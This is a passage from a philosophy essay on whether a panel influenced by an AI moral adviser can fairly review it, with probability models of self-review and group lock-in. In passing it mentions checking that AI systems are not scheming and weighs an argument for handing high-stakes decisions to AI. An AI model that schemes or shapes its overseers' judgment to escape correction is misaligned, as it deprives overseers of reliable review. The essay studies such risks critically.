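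A more radical reply is that circularity never makes reasoning bad. Suppose a woman remembers hanging her keys on the hook but finds them in the fridge, and remembers paying the gas bill but then gets a reminder. After several such surprises, she concludes that her memory has become unreliable. Her conclusion is sensible, even though she needs her memory for every item on the list. Now suppose she also remembers her doctor telling her that some new tablets cause forgetfulness for about a week. When the week is over and the surprises have stopped, she may reasonably begin to trust her memory again, although she relies on it to recall what the doctor said.

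On this view, a rational person weighs all her beliefs together, much as people do in reflective equilibrium, and asks whether the whole supports trusting the source; calling her reasoning "circular" adds nothing. This is an attractive account of the woman with the keys, and it suits a panel of experienced people better than Roxanne's story does. But the woman's evidence could contradict her memory, and it did, because the keys were in the fridge whatever she remembered. If all the evidence counts, we have to ask how different the panel's evidence would have been if the adviser had been unsound. Some of it, such as a nurse's knowledge of how relatives act once they have been warned, might have been very different. But if the adviser would have persuaded the members of its view whether or not the view was true, the fact that they held it in December is not evidence for it.

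### Power that produces its own acceptance

Political philosophers have studied self-review on a larger scale, mostly in states and families. Bernard Williams thought that political rule differs from mere domination because a state owes everyone it rules a justification they can accept. But a state that runs the schools and the broadcasters can produce that acceptance itself. Williams therefore added the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a power does not count in its favour if that power produced it. He put this most strongly in a passage quoted in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022). If someone learns that the "sole reason" he accepts a moral claim is that somebody's power made him accept it, Williams thought, he has no reason to go on accepting it.

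Williams was writing about coercive power, and the adviser coerces nobody. However, Aytac argues that the principle is about how people form beliefs and applies even where nobody is dominated. For example, a man may accept his government's account of itself because he identifies with its power over some other group. State power has produced his acceptance without being used on him. Aytac thinks this makes the principle a poor test of whether a state dominates its citizens. But a critic of AI advice can use the same case to argue that the principle may apply to an adviser that only persuades, if the fault lies in the circularity rather than the coercion.

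*Ideology Critique without Morality* (Aytac and Rossi 2023) develops the principle in this direction and treats self-justifying power as an epistemic fault, whether or not it is also a moral one. It compares such power to a journal editor relying on a referee's report that the author wrote about her own paper. The editor would be reckless even if the author knew the paper's weaknesses better than anyone. The main example is a patriarchal society where people accept the rule of fathers because they believe fathers have everyone's best interests at heart. *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?* (Rossi 2025) shortens this belief to "father knows best". People hold it because their fathers taught it to them, so approval based on it is poor evidence that fathers rule well, even if the fathers do know best.

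On this account, a dominant group is likely to persuade itself that it deserves to dominate, because people tend to credit information that suits their own group's position, a tendency psychologists call politically motivated reasoning. The group's power then allows it to spread this belief to everyone else and protect it from challenge. Aytac and Rossi use Bergmann's distinction to call this circle malignant, because the people at the top are not trustworthy about their own position. They hold that a belief should lose its standing if hierarchical power explains why it is widespread and its persistence helps preserve the social order that depends on that power.

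A belief can lose its standing and still be true. One man may support absolute monarchy because his teachers drilled it into him, and another because he read Hobbes's *Leviathan* and found it convincing. Only the first man's support is tainted. Aytac and Rossi take a real example from research on the Middle East and North Africa. Some governments there keep family laws that place women under the protection or control of male relatives, and families teach children to obey their fathers. Politicians then defend their own authority by presenting themselves as fathers of the nation, which appeals to family norms that the state helps to maintain.

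The panel's adviser differs from these fathers in some ways. Nothing in the story suggests that it reasoned to defend its own position. It also could not shield its advice from challenge, since two members still disagreed with it in December. And unlike the fathers, who taught their children about fathers, it taught the panel about patients and their sisters.

Aytac and Rossi need to explain why their argument does not condemn every school, and their explanation depends on what is taught. A mathematics teacher's belief that she deserves her authority may be self-serving, they point out, but her belief that Pythagoras's theorem has a proof need not be. A pupil who accepts the theorem mainly because the teacher said so has not grasped it. In the political cases, by contrast, the belief people learn is the one that justifies the hierarchy. On this test, the adviser looks more like the teacher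 than like the father.

The review makes it look more like the father. Once the members judge the adviser by whether it was right about the sister, their reason for trusting it is what they learned about sisters. A pupil who wants to know whether her teacher is good at mathematics can work through the proof. A panel member can work through the adviser's argument too, but she will eventually reach a claim like "a serious risk to one person's life outweighs another person's wish for secrecy." She has to judge that claim by her own sense of what outweighs what, which may have changed during the year.

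### Whether the principle condemns too much

Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, argues that Williams's principle cannot separate good acceptance from bad, because people learn many true things from those in power. He describes a "power loop" as an authority's attempt to justify itself to the people under its power that is itself an exercise of that power, and so raises again the question it was supposed to settle. Schools are full of such loops, since they teach habits of obedience to the state that decides what they teach. But schools also teach Boyle's law and the binomial theorem, perhaps by compulsion, and nobody thinks that compulsion makes it a mistake to accept them. A rule that rejected every belief instilled by power would reject these too.

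An obvious repair is to ask whether people would have accepted the belief without the power. Newey replies that this question often has no clear answer, because in some imaginable histories the citizens reject their government and in others they accept it anyway. It is similarly unclear whether the panel members who changed their minds about the sister would have done so without the adviser. Two of their colleagues already wanted to tell her in January. A year of argument with those two might have persuaded the others, as might a case in which an unwarned sister died, but they might also still be keeping the secret.

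Sleat (2023), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, objects specifically to Aytac and Rossi's version. He argues that having an interest in a belief does not guarantee that the interest has distorted anyone's reasoning. At most, it gives a reason to suspect the belief, which does not show that nobody is justified in holding it. He also thinks the test rules out far too many beliefs. Every hierarchy has beliefs that justify it, and the people at the top always have an interest in those beliefs. If that interest is enough to fail the test, it is hard to see how the beliefs behind any hierarchy could pass.

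Sleat's remaining objection is that when people accuse someone of motivated reasoning, they are usually explaining a mistake. A mother who refuses to believe that her son takes drugs is deceiving herself only if the evidence shows that he does. Without a mistake to explain, the accusation amounts only to saying that the belief is convenient. He adds that philosophers disagree about what would count as a mistake in moral beliefs.

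This objection applies to AI advice as well. Suppose a critic says that the adviser misled the panel about the sister. She has to name something the members overlooked or undervalued, perhaps the patient's fear of what her family will do when they find out, and say how much it should have counted. That is a moral claim, and the members will answer it from their new point of view. So in trying to show that the adviser corrupted the panel, she will soon be arguing from contested convictions of her own. Her case is stronger if she claims only that the review was unlikely to detect an unsound adviser, because she can say that without taking a side about the sister.

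Aytac and Rossi accept that their test may discredit beliefs that support many states, corporations and families, and they regard this as an advantage of their view. They limit the test in two ways. Every society needs some hierarchy to pass on its norms, so they object only to hierarchy beyond this minimum, though they do not claim to know where the minimum lies. They also exempt expertise that people can check by its results. Patients cannot judge a doctor's reasoning, but they can compare the results of medicine with those of faith healing. People have no obvious way to check a moral adviser like this, since those who disagree about the sister may also disagree about which results are good.

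Rossi answers Sleat more directly, denying that he wants to reject moral commitments wholesale. He wants people to examine how power has influenced a commitment before they rely on it, which he says one may see as an expanded form of reflective equilibrium. This principle is milder than the one Sleat attacks, and for the panel it implies much the same advice as Yarandi's about gray cases.

In *Radical Realism and the Motivated Reasoning Connection*, Kreutz defends the same approach against another critic, Rebecca Clark, who argues that vicious circles can occur without motivated reasoning. In one of her examples, reforms of land law gradually lead the public to think of land as naturally owned by individuals, although nobody formed the belief in a self-serving way. Kreutz replies that the people who stood to gain from such reforms plausibly drove them. In her other example, a powerful group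 lies to a weaker one, and Kreutz thinks such a case is too blatant to need this kind of analysis. He thinks circularity is the basic fault and explains what is wrong with motivated reasoning.

The dispute between Clark and Kreutz matters more for AI than for land law. If the fault requires a teacher with an interest in the lesson, critics of the panel must show that the adviser, or the company that built it, has something like an interest in the reviewers' good opinion. If circularity alone is enough, they don't have to show this. But Kreutz explicitly leaves open whether a circular argument can ever support its conclusion, and Barnett's argument suggests that circularity is not a separate fault. Rossi offers the critics a safer basis. He treats motivated reasoning as one mechanism among several, along with control of information, echo chambers and pressure to conform, and he asks whether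 the process that formed a belief is reliable. For the panel, this means asking how likely the review was to approve a sound adviser and how likely it was to approve an unsound one.

### How much an approval is worth

An illustration with assumed figures shows how the answer depends on the adviser's influence. Let s be the probability that the panel merely echoes the adviser's approval of itself. Otherwise, with probability 1 − s, the panel uses judgment that the adviser has not shaped. In that case it approves a sound adviser 80 per cent of the time and an unsound one 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of an approval is then

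(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.2(1 − s)).

| s | Panel approves a sound adviser | Panel approves an unsound adviser | Likelihood ratio of approval | Panel rejects an unsound adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% | about 1.07 | 8% |

Suppose the hospital group initially thought the adviser was as likely to be sound as not. If the panel approves, the probability that the adviser is sound rises from 50 per cent to 80 per cent when s is 0, to 60 per cent when s is 0.5, and to about 52 per cent when s is 0.9. When s is 1, the panel always approves and the ratio is 1, so its approval is no more evidence that the adviser is sound than the man's own word is evidence of his honesty in Reid's example.

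Unlike approval, rejection does not become weaker evidence as the adviser's influence grows. The panel rejects a sound adviser with probability 0.2(1 − s) and an unsound one with probability 0.8(1 − s). The factor 1 − s cancels, so the ratio is 1 to 4 for every value of s below 1. If the panel objects, the probability that the adviser is sound falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, whether the members consulted the adviser once or every day for a year. Influence does make objections rarer. At s = 0.9 the panel objects to an unsound adviser 8 per cent of the time instead of 80. A hospital group that suspects heavy influence should therefore discount the panel's praise but take any complaint seriously.

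This result assumes that sound and unsound advisers are equally good at getting the panel to echo them. Perhaps sound advisers are more persuasive, because good arguments are easier to accept. If s is 0.6 for a sound adviser and 0.4 for an unsound one, the ratio for approval is 0.92/0.52, or about 1.8 to 1, and the ratio for rejection is 1 to 6. Or perhaps unsound advisers are more persuasive, because they tell people what they would like to hear. Swapping the two values of s gives ratios of about 1.3 to 1 for approval and 3 to 8 for rejection. Both cases change the strength of the evidence, but a rejection is still stronger evidence than an approval.

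The model also assumes that members who do not echo the adviser judge as well as they ever did. This may be too generous, given Mitchell and colleagues' worry that overseers could lose their critical skill. If the members' own judgment declined until they approved 60 per cent of sound advisers and 40 per cent of unsound ones, the ratio would be only 3 to 2 for approval and 2 to 3 for rejection, even with s at 0. Both approvals and complaints would then have lost much of their value as evidence.

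The formula applies to any adviser, so it also covers a seven-year-old judging her father, a congregation judging its church, or citizens judging the state whose schools they attended. In some of these cases s may well be 0.9 or more, so critics cannot say that AI introduced self-review. Nor can they say that reviewers' approval becomes worthless as soon as an adviser has influenced them, because the damage depends on how large s is. But this also counts against the claim that one circle is as good as another. An approval has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 when s is 0.1 and almost no value when s is 0.9, although both panels are to some extent judging the adviser by what it taught them. A defender of parity has to argue that s is no higher for AI advisers than for parents, churches and states.

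A single value of s is also too simple, because any real reviewer's s depends on the kind of fault. People have often condemned a church by standards they learned from it. A parishioner whose priest taught her to be honest can use that standard to condemn the priest for embezzling. Self-review can work well when the source breaks the standards it teaches, but it works badly when those standards are wrong. The panel would probably object if it caught the adviser inventing a statistic about how many warned relatives seek treatment, so s may be close to 0 for that kind of fault. For a mistake about how much a patient's privacy matters, s could be far higher.

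## The view that an AI adviser could improve on the ordinary circle

On a third view, the panel's January judgment was not very good to begin with, and an adviser might supply some of what it lacked. Seven people wanted to keep the patient's secret because of their upbringing and training. They had met only a few of the arguments on the question, and nobody had checked whether they would have voted the same way on another day. Defenders of parity and their critics both treat this judgment as a fair starting point. The defenders say the adviser did nothing to it that parents and teachers had not already done, while the critics say the adviser may have spoiled it. The third view draws on critics of reflective equilibrium and on philosophers who have proposed AI systems as moral advisers.

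### The case against inherited judgments

Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had given any reason to think that more strongly held moral beliefs are more credible. If seven members are sure that doctors must keep secrets, their certainty doesn't show that the belief is credible.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) made the point with the extreme case of a man who judges that morality requires him to kill people at random. He is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain, so his judgment meets Rawls's criteria for a considered judgment. If he finds a principle that fits it and gives up whatever conflicts with them, he reaches reflective equilibrium. They concluded that the method should admit only judgments that are already justified. Knight doubts this, because people often have little evidence even for moral judgments they hold firmly, and a strict rule might leave them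 with almost no judgments to use.

Other critics try to explain where the bad judgments come from. R. M. Hare suspected prejudice. Peter Singer blamed evolution, using two cases about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001) showed more activity in areas linked to emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer argues that people react more strongly to pushing because our ancestors could kill at close quarters for a very long time, whereas nobody could kill by throwing a railway switch until a century or two ago. He sees no moral importance in how long each way of killing has been possible, so he thinks the stronger reaction is not evidence about right and wrong. A critic might distrust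 the panel's judgment for a similar reason, since its doctors had met the frightened patient but knew her sister only as a name in a file.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and wording of cases influence even philosophers' moral judgments. This finding is harder to dismiss than Singer's story about evolution because it doesn't depend on a theory about which judgments are right. Philosophers think that the order of two cases is irrelevant, so when order affects their judgments, they fail by their own standard.

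The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects defenders' answers to all of these objections. T. M. Scanlon says the justification comes from examining and revising judgments, so it is unfair to complain about the judgments people start with. Folke Tersman points out that anyone convinced by Singer's argument can use it within the method, either by excluding the suspect judgments at the start or by revising them later. The random killer is like a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who will reach silly conclusions while apparently following scientific procedure, and few people blame the procedure. Yuri Cath suggests that a perverse conclusion may not even be unreasonable for someone who starts so far from the rest of us.

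Singer found this sort of reply exasperating and called a method that can absorb every criticism "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely accepted the description but denied that it was a serious objection, because the method still rules out giving any class of judgments special authority in advance.

These replies are good, but they defend the method at its best. Tersman's answer helps only people who have come across Singer's argument or a similar one. Rawls's ideal was to consider every principle a person might plausibly hold and every relevant argument for it. He doubted that anyone could do this, and in his own work he compared his theory with a few familiar rivals. The panel in January had done much less than Rawls. So a defender of the third view can grant that wide reflective equilibrium would correct many inherited errors, but point out that hardly anyone comes close to reaching it without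 help.

### What an adviser could add

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an AI moral adviser before today's language models existed. They drew on Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who gives everyone the same verdict, their adviser would take account of each person's principles and values. They argued that it would help people reach both narrow and wide reflective equilibrium.

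Suppose the panel had instead asked such an adviser in January to examine its past decisions before recommending anything. The adviser might have found that the members had told the partner of an infectious patient in eleven cases out of twelve, over the patient's objection, but had never told a relative about a gene. The members may have had a reason for the difference, or they may never have compared the two kinds of case. People can find such conflicts without a machine, but few panels reread ten years of files.

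The adviser could then raise arguments that nobody on the panel had heard. One is that a genetic result belongs to the family as much as to the patient, because it is about all of them. An argument against this is that some people have good reason to fear their relatives. The adviser could also describe places where doctors routinely talk to the family before the patient, and explain how people there defend and criticise the practice. Without the adviser, a panel member who grew up in one tradition would have to depend on whichever colleagues and books she happened to encounter.

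An AI adviser could also watch for known distortions. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen (2015) imagined a system that monitors people's bodies, moods and surroundings and warns them when something may be impairing their moral judgment. A simpler system could give the members the same cases in different orders and tell them when the order had changed their votes.

The adviser can do all of this without saying whether the sister should know. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed an assistant that questions users about their reasons and leaves the conclusions to them. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argued that AI would do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it aimed to improve their ability to decide for themselves.

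Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, explain why this design matters. A man can let a colleague know that it is raining by telling her or by pointing at the window. If he tells her, she has to rely on his word, but if he points, she sees the rain for herself and his reliability no longer matters much. Landes and colleagues call the first kind of learning deference and the second inspiration. Inspiration can work even when the speaker doesn't know what he is talking about. In their example, a man always jokes that his colleague has botched her statistics, and one day the joke makes her realize that she has.

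This partly answers the charge of self-review. If the adviser points out the conflict between the partners and the sister, and the members check the files and see it, they do not need to trust the adviser to know that the conflict exists. In the terms of the last section, a Socratic adviser could influence the panel a good deal while the probability that the panel merely echoes it stays low.

But pointing at a window works because there is rain outside, whereas the files do not show the members which way to resolve a conflict. When they see that they treat partners and sisters differently, they can either start telling sisters or stop telling partners. An adviser that always lists telling sisters as the first option could steer them without asserting anything. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) worry that even a Socratic assistant's standard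 of logical rigour may favour some views of morality, for instance by leaving too little room for emotion. Inspiration also relies on the learner's own sense of what is plausible, which Brandt said nobody had shown to be credible.

### Whose values the adviser returns

The early proposals tried to avoid imposing values by taking them from the user. A person would enter her values or choose a moral framework, and the adviser would work out what they required. Landes and colleagues object that such an adviser helps only people whose values are already right. The panel in January would have entered a strong commitment to confidentiality, and the adviser would have told them to keep the secret and given them many reasons to do so.

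Giubilini and colleagues object instead that these designs treat a person's values as fixed. They think people often learn what they value from their choices, and that these choices also shape their values. They call this a circular dynamic and suggest that assistance from outside the loop might help. They propose a language model that developers would adjust using the person's writings, conversations and perhaps records of behaviour, so that it could infer what she values and how this has changed. It might show an environmentalist that she has taken every flight home to her family for ten years, despite what she says about carbon. This could be useful to know, but it is hard to see how such a model would be outside the loop, since it learns her values from the choices the loop produced.

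One could instead fit the adviser to the person the user would like to be. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, describes an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of who she aspires to be, and gives advice meant to help her become more like the second. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to become one again asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has cooked. The adviser reminds her of this hope, and she replies that she no longer cares about being vegetarian. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses because the food smells good.

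The Anchoring Problem, as Lang calls it, is the difficulty of telling which reference point to use. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values she set out with and may stop her from growing. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she now says she wants to become and may indulge every weakness. Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what changed and why, and expects a fuller explanation when a change is large, sudden or poorly motivated. It cannot forbid the change, but it can decline to update its picture of her until she gives some explanation.

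For the panel, this design has an advantage over grandparents, parents and priests, who seldom keep a record of what people have told them. People are often unaware of how much their views have changed. With a record, a member who says in December that she has always favoured telling the sister could see her January vote and the reasons she gave for it.

However, Lang's adviser has to decide whether a change is genuine, and in the panel's case the adviser helped to cause the change. If it holds to the values the members had in January, it will tell them to go back to keeping the secret. If it follows their values as they change, it will endorse views it helped to give them. Reasoning together is better than either, but a member who has absorbed the adviser's arguments will find it easy to give reasons the adviser accepts. Lang recognizes a version of this danger. A user who thinks the adviser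 knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about her values, and the claim may then come true.

Lang also considers a sincere eugenicist who wants an adviser to help him live up to his ideals. Developers could exclude values as repugnant as his, and Lang hopes that close self-examination would weaken bad values anyway. It might, but the random killer has examined himself thoroughly. Lang admits that a personalized adviser tells a user only what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be. Its advice is evidence about right and wrong only if there are independent reasons to trust the values she aspires to. So the adviser may help her live by her ideals, but that does not answer Brandt.

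### Errors an adviser could inherit

An adviser with values of its own would not simply repeat the user's. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes the hope that artificial advisers would judge moral questions without people's prejudice and cognitive bias. But developers train language models on text that people wrote, and then commonly adjust them with people's feedback, so an adviser's values would come at least partly from people. If Singer is right about the footbridge, much of the training text contains the reaction he distrusts.

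Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what evolutionary debunking arguments imply for attempts to give AI systems good values. In their illustration, a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia learns that he once swallowed a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but he has lost his reason for holding it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some of these arguments are directed against a single group of values, such as the preference for our own species, and others against all moral values.

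Dale and Saad consider debunking arguments highly controversial, but they think anyone trying to align AI with human values has to deal with them. A system that learns by imitating people will pick up a sensible response to these arguments only if the people it imitates have one, and the experts disagree. Human feedback has the same weakness, since most people have never thought about the arguments, and Dale and Saad would not rest a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary adult responds to one. Developers who mishandle the arguments may also pass on their mistakes to the system.

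An AI adviser could also correct too much. Dale and Saad imagine a system that learns to reject favouritism towards one's own species because it comes from tribal instincts. The system might then reject everything that comes from those instincts, including justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Such an adviser might tell the panel that a doctor owes her own patient nothing more than she owes a stranger. Dale and Saad therefore think it safer for a powerful AI to change its values too little in response to debunking than too much, provided that people can still correct it. A parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks could provide this caution if it could act only when most or all of its members agreed.

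Their main concern is with systems that act, and an adviser can be bolder because its users can reject its suggestions. But a cautious adviser will still leave most inherited values unchanged. It may improve on the ordinary circle in cases where people already have some reason to doubt themselves, without replacing their central moral judgments.

The third view has another problem with debunking, because it makes sense only if people are bad enough at moral judgment to need help but good enough to recognize it. If inherited judgment is nearly sound, people have little to gain from an adviser. But Dale and Saad also describe an ambitious argument on which our values are so deeply mistaken that we cannot even make a reasonable guess at the correct ones. If that argument is right, nobody could recognize a good adviser, because any rule for choosing better values would also rest on a value judgment,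 which the argument would undermine.

### Recognizing an improvement

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually pass most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality and change their values as they learn. Bentham's Bulldog reasons that nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious error. Keeping people in charge with AI advice would not be enough, the essay argues, because they would ignore the advice that mattered most. It compares them to an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, who would not improve his play.

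This view reverses the worry about the panel. If the adviser is the better judge, then a reviewer who has kept her January standards is the worse judge but can still veto its advice, and she will reject exactly the corrections that her upbringing makes hard to accept. Anyone who wants reviewers to stay independent of the adviser has to admit this drawback.

But an amateur who cannot follow Carlsen's reasoning at chess can still see that he wins. Landes and colleagues similarly mention that professional players of the board game Go played better after studying how AI systems play. The essay concedes that ethics does not seem verifiable in the way many other subjects are. It says that, once there is assurance that an AI is good at philosophy, "we ask the AI" whether what it endorses is objectively valuable.

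The essay requires assurance about an AI adviser before anyone relies on its advice, which is better than asking Reid's man, whose honesty is in doubt, whether he is honest. It suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AI systems do philosophy better than the best people do. It also proposes gathering evidence that the systems are not scheming and trying them on lower-stakes decisions. Philosophers can often recognize good work by people they disagree with, so a survey would provide some evidence. But a talented philosopher can defend a terrible view, so the survey would test the systems' philosophical skill more than whether their views are right.

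Some signs of improvement, such as greater consistency, do not depend on the adviser's word or on any agreement about the sister. Suppose each member judges forty cases twice, a few weeks apart and in a different order, with no access to the adviser. One member contradicts herself on ten cases when the test is run in January, and on four when it is run again in December. She has become more consistent, which is a standard she already accepted in January. This result could mislead, because a member who had learned to say "tell the relative" every time would never contradict herself. The hospital group would therefore also want to check whether she still judges cases differently when she has good reason to.

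It could also check facts. If the members used to think that nearly all warned relatives seek treatment, and their estimates have moved closer to the hospital's records, they have learned something about the world. And it could take the adviser away and give the members an unfamiliar problem, such as a sperm donor who carries the gene and has eleven children he has never met. Landes and colleagues stress, following Alison Hills, that someone who understands why an act is wrong can deal with new cases better than someone who only knows that it is wrong. If the members can work through the donor's case and explain their reasons to a colleague who has never used the adviser, they have learned more than its verdicts.

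Scanlon suggests that two people who reach different equilibria go back to the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. One person could compare her own views at two dates in the same way. A member might find that she changed her mind on learning that the disease was treatable, which she would have counted as a good reason in January. Or she might find only that the adviser had repeated its recommendation to tell the sister until the idea stopped seeming strange. But a long series of steps that each looked reasonable at the time can still lead to a bad conclusion. Dale and Saad raise a similar worry about AI systems, which might remain aligned after any single debunking argument but not after a sequence of them.

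An adviser could improve the panel in all these ways, and the hospital group could find out whether it had. But these tests could miss a steady bias against privacy, as the paired cases of sister and brother would, and the members could end up steadier and better informed but slightly wrong. The random killer could pass the tests too, because his judgments are stable, he has his facts right, and he can explain his principle. We can tell he is wrong because almost everyone else who thinks about the matter disagrees with him.

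## Whether agreement counts when one adviser stands behind it

The disagreement of almost everyone else is strong evidence against the random killer because those people come from different families, religions and places. If they had all taken their view from one adviser, it would be much weaker evidence. Critics who worry about centralization think AI advice could make moral agreement in general weaker evidence in this way. Suppose the hospital group doubts its own panel and asks reviewers at ten other hospitals whether doctors should tell the sister, and all ten say yes. If the reviewers have all spent the year consulting the same adviser, they may be repeating that adviser's opinion rather than giving ten independent reasons to tell her.

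### Two supports from one source

Reflective equilibrium already includes a rule against counting the same support twice. Daniels requires the background theories that support a moral principle to rest on different judgments from those that support the principle directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the independence constraint and reports Haslett's objection that people would hold back some of the judgments supporting the principle so that they could use them later to support the theories. Knight answered that holding a judgment back changes nothing, because a judgment that supports the principle counts as support even when it is held back.

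The constraint can catch people who cheat, but its more serious purpose is to guard against accidental fit. A principle can happen to fit every case someone has considered, much as a scientific generalization can fit the observations without being a law of nature. Checking the principle against a theory with separate support tests it further. Michael DePaul thought that considering more cases could give people the same protection, and the encyclopedia suggests that it may be best to do both.

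Suppose the panel adopts the principle that doctors may break a confidence to prevent a death, because it fits the members' judgment about the sister. They support the principle with a theory that medical privacy exists to protect patients from employers and strangers, not from their families. They base this theory on a separate judgment, that a surgeon may tell a husband how his wife's operation went. The panel has met Daniels's constraint. But if the adviser taught the members both judgments and gives privacy too little weight, both judgments are likely to err in the same direction. Considering more cases will not expose the mistake if the adviser supplied the verdicts on those cases too.

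So the panel's judgments must be independent as well as different. In probability theory, this means that if you already knew the truth, learning one judgment would not help you predict the other.

### Ten reviewers and one adviser

C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even rather unreliable witnesses can make a story very probable if they tell it independently, because their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the story were false. Erik Olsson, and also Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, later studied such cases with probability theory. Agreement raises the probability of a claim if the witnesses are independent and each has at least a little credibility.

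Suppose each of the ten outside reviewers is right 70 per cent of the time on questions like the one about the sister, and the hospital group thought either answer equally likely before asking them. If the reviewers are independent, the odds that their unanimous answer is right are (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. If they all repeat one adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as if the group had asked only the adviser. If the reviewers are independent but have no credibility, meaning each is right half the time, the odds stay even however many agree.

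Real reviewers would fall somewhere in between. Suppose each adopts the adviser's view with some fixed probability and otherwise judges for herself, still with 70 per cent reliability. The hospital group sees only that all ten agree.

| How often each reviewer adopts the adviser's view | Odds that the unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|
| Never | about 4,800 to 1 |
| Half the time | about 34 to 1 |
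| Nine times in ten | about 3.6 to 1 |
| Always | about 2.3 to 1 (7 to 3) |

When ten reviewers share one adviser, their agreement is still good evidence if each follows the adviser half the time. If each follows it nine times in ten, asking all ten is hardly better than asking one.

In 2001, Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. Counting the experts on each side doesn't help if one side consists of followers who would believe whatever their leader said. But a follower's agreement can add some evidence if she would have been less likely to agree had the leader been wrong. Suppose each of the ten reviewers accepts every correct recommendation from the adviser and rejects 40% of wrong ones, independently of the other reviewers. The odds that a recommendation they all accept is right are then (7/3) × (1/0.6)^10, or about 390 to 1, even though no reviewer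 has an opinion before the adviser does.

This result is encouraging for people who want to use AI advice critically, but it depends largely on the reviewers catching different mistakes. A bad argument that persuades one experienced doctor will often persuade another. If all ten reviewers would fall for the same arguments, the tenth's agreement adds nothing to the first's.

A defender of parity can point out that the same reasoning applies to people who have never used an AI adviser. The seven members who wanted to keep the secret in January may all have learned medical ethics from the same textbook. If so, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, and the hospital group had no more reason to rely on it than on the agreement in December. Critics who say AI advice is worse need to show that it makes people's judgments depend on each other more than textbooks, schools and friends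 already do.

### The lock-in model

So far the adviser has influenced the reviewers without learning from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which influence runs both ways. A group of people and AI systems tries to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone measures the number with some random error and updates a private average of their own measurements. Everyone also has an overall belief, which combines this private average with the overall beliefs that others reported at the previous step. More confident beliefs get more weight.

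The trust matrix is a table of numbers showing how much the members of a group count one another's beliefs, with a row and a column for each member. A 0 means one member ignores another. A 0.5 means she treats the other's belief as half as well supported as he claims, a 1 means she takes it at face value, and a number above 1 means she trusts him more than herself.

In the AI case, one system serves N − 1 users who never talk to each other. The AI gives each user trust λ1, which represents how strongly it learns from people's preferences, and each user gives the AI trust λ2. The problem is double counting. A user tells the AI that she leans towards telling the sister. The AI combines this with what other users have said and reports that telling her is probably right. The user takes the report as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She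 then tells the AI that she is more confident, and it treats this as new evidence.

Suppose 100 users consult one AI, and the trust weights λ1 and λ2 are both 0.1. If each user reports one unit of confidence, the AI counts a tenth of each report and gets 10 units. Each user then counts a tenth of those 10 units and gets 1, the same amount they reported. If both weights are 0.09, only 0.81 units come back, and the repeated confidence shrinks with each trip round the loop. If both are 0.11, 1.21 units come back, and after fifty trips the original unit has grown to nearly 14,000. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so the repeated confidence from the earliest ones soon outweighs them.

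The threshold is therefore (N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1. Above it, as Qiu and colleagues argue in their proof, the probability that the group's beliefs settle on the true value is zero, while at or below it the probability is one. They also ran the model on a computer 15 times at each of three settings. At 0.9 the group approached the truth, at 1.0 it did so with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a false value. (The printed theorem refers to the private averages, which always approach the truth, but its proof concerns the overall beliefs.)

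"False" here only means not exactly true. If a hundred users make unbiased and independent errors, the average of their first measurements will typically be about ten times closer to the truth than a single user's measurement, so the group might lock in an answer that is nearly right. The model is more worrying if everyone begins with the same bias. A group without the loop would go wrong then too, but it could still change its mind if better evidence arrived later.

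### Hubs and circles of friends

The theorem applies to any pattern of trust, including groups with no AI in them. The important quantity is the trust matrix's spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which old confidence grows at each step. For an AI hub it is √((N − 1)λ1λ2), because a trip round the loop takes two steps. If there is no hub and everyone trusts k other people at weight w, it is kw. A group whose members each trust five friends in it at 0.3 therefore has a spectral radius of 1.5, well over the threshold. This supports the parity reply, because it shows that circles of friends can also lock themselves into a false belief.

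But a hub's strength can grow with the number of users. A network of friends has a strength of 1.5 in a village or in a country of 60 million, as long as everyone trusts five people at 0.3. A hub with trust of only 0.01 in each direction has a strength of 0.1 with 100 users, 1 with 10,000 and 10 with a million, so it could lock in a huge population even if each member barely trusts it.

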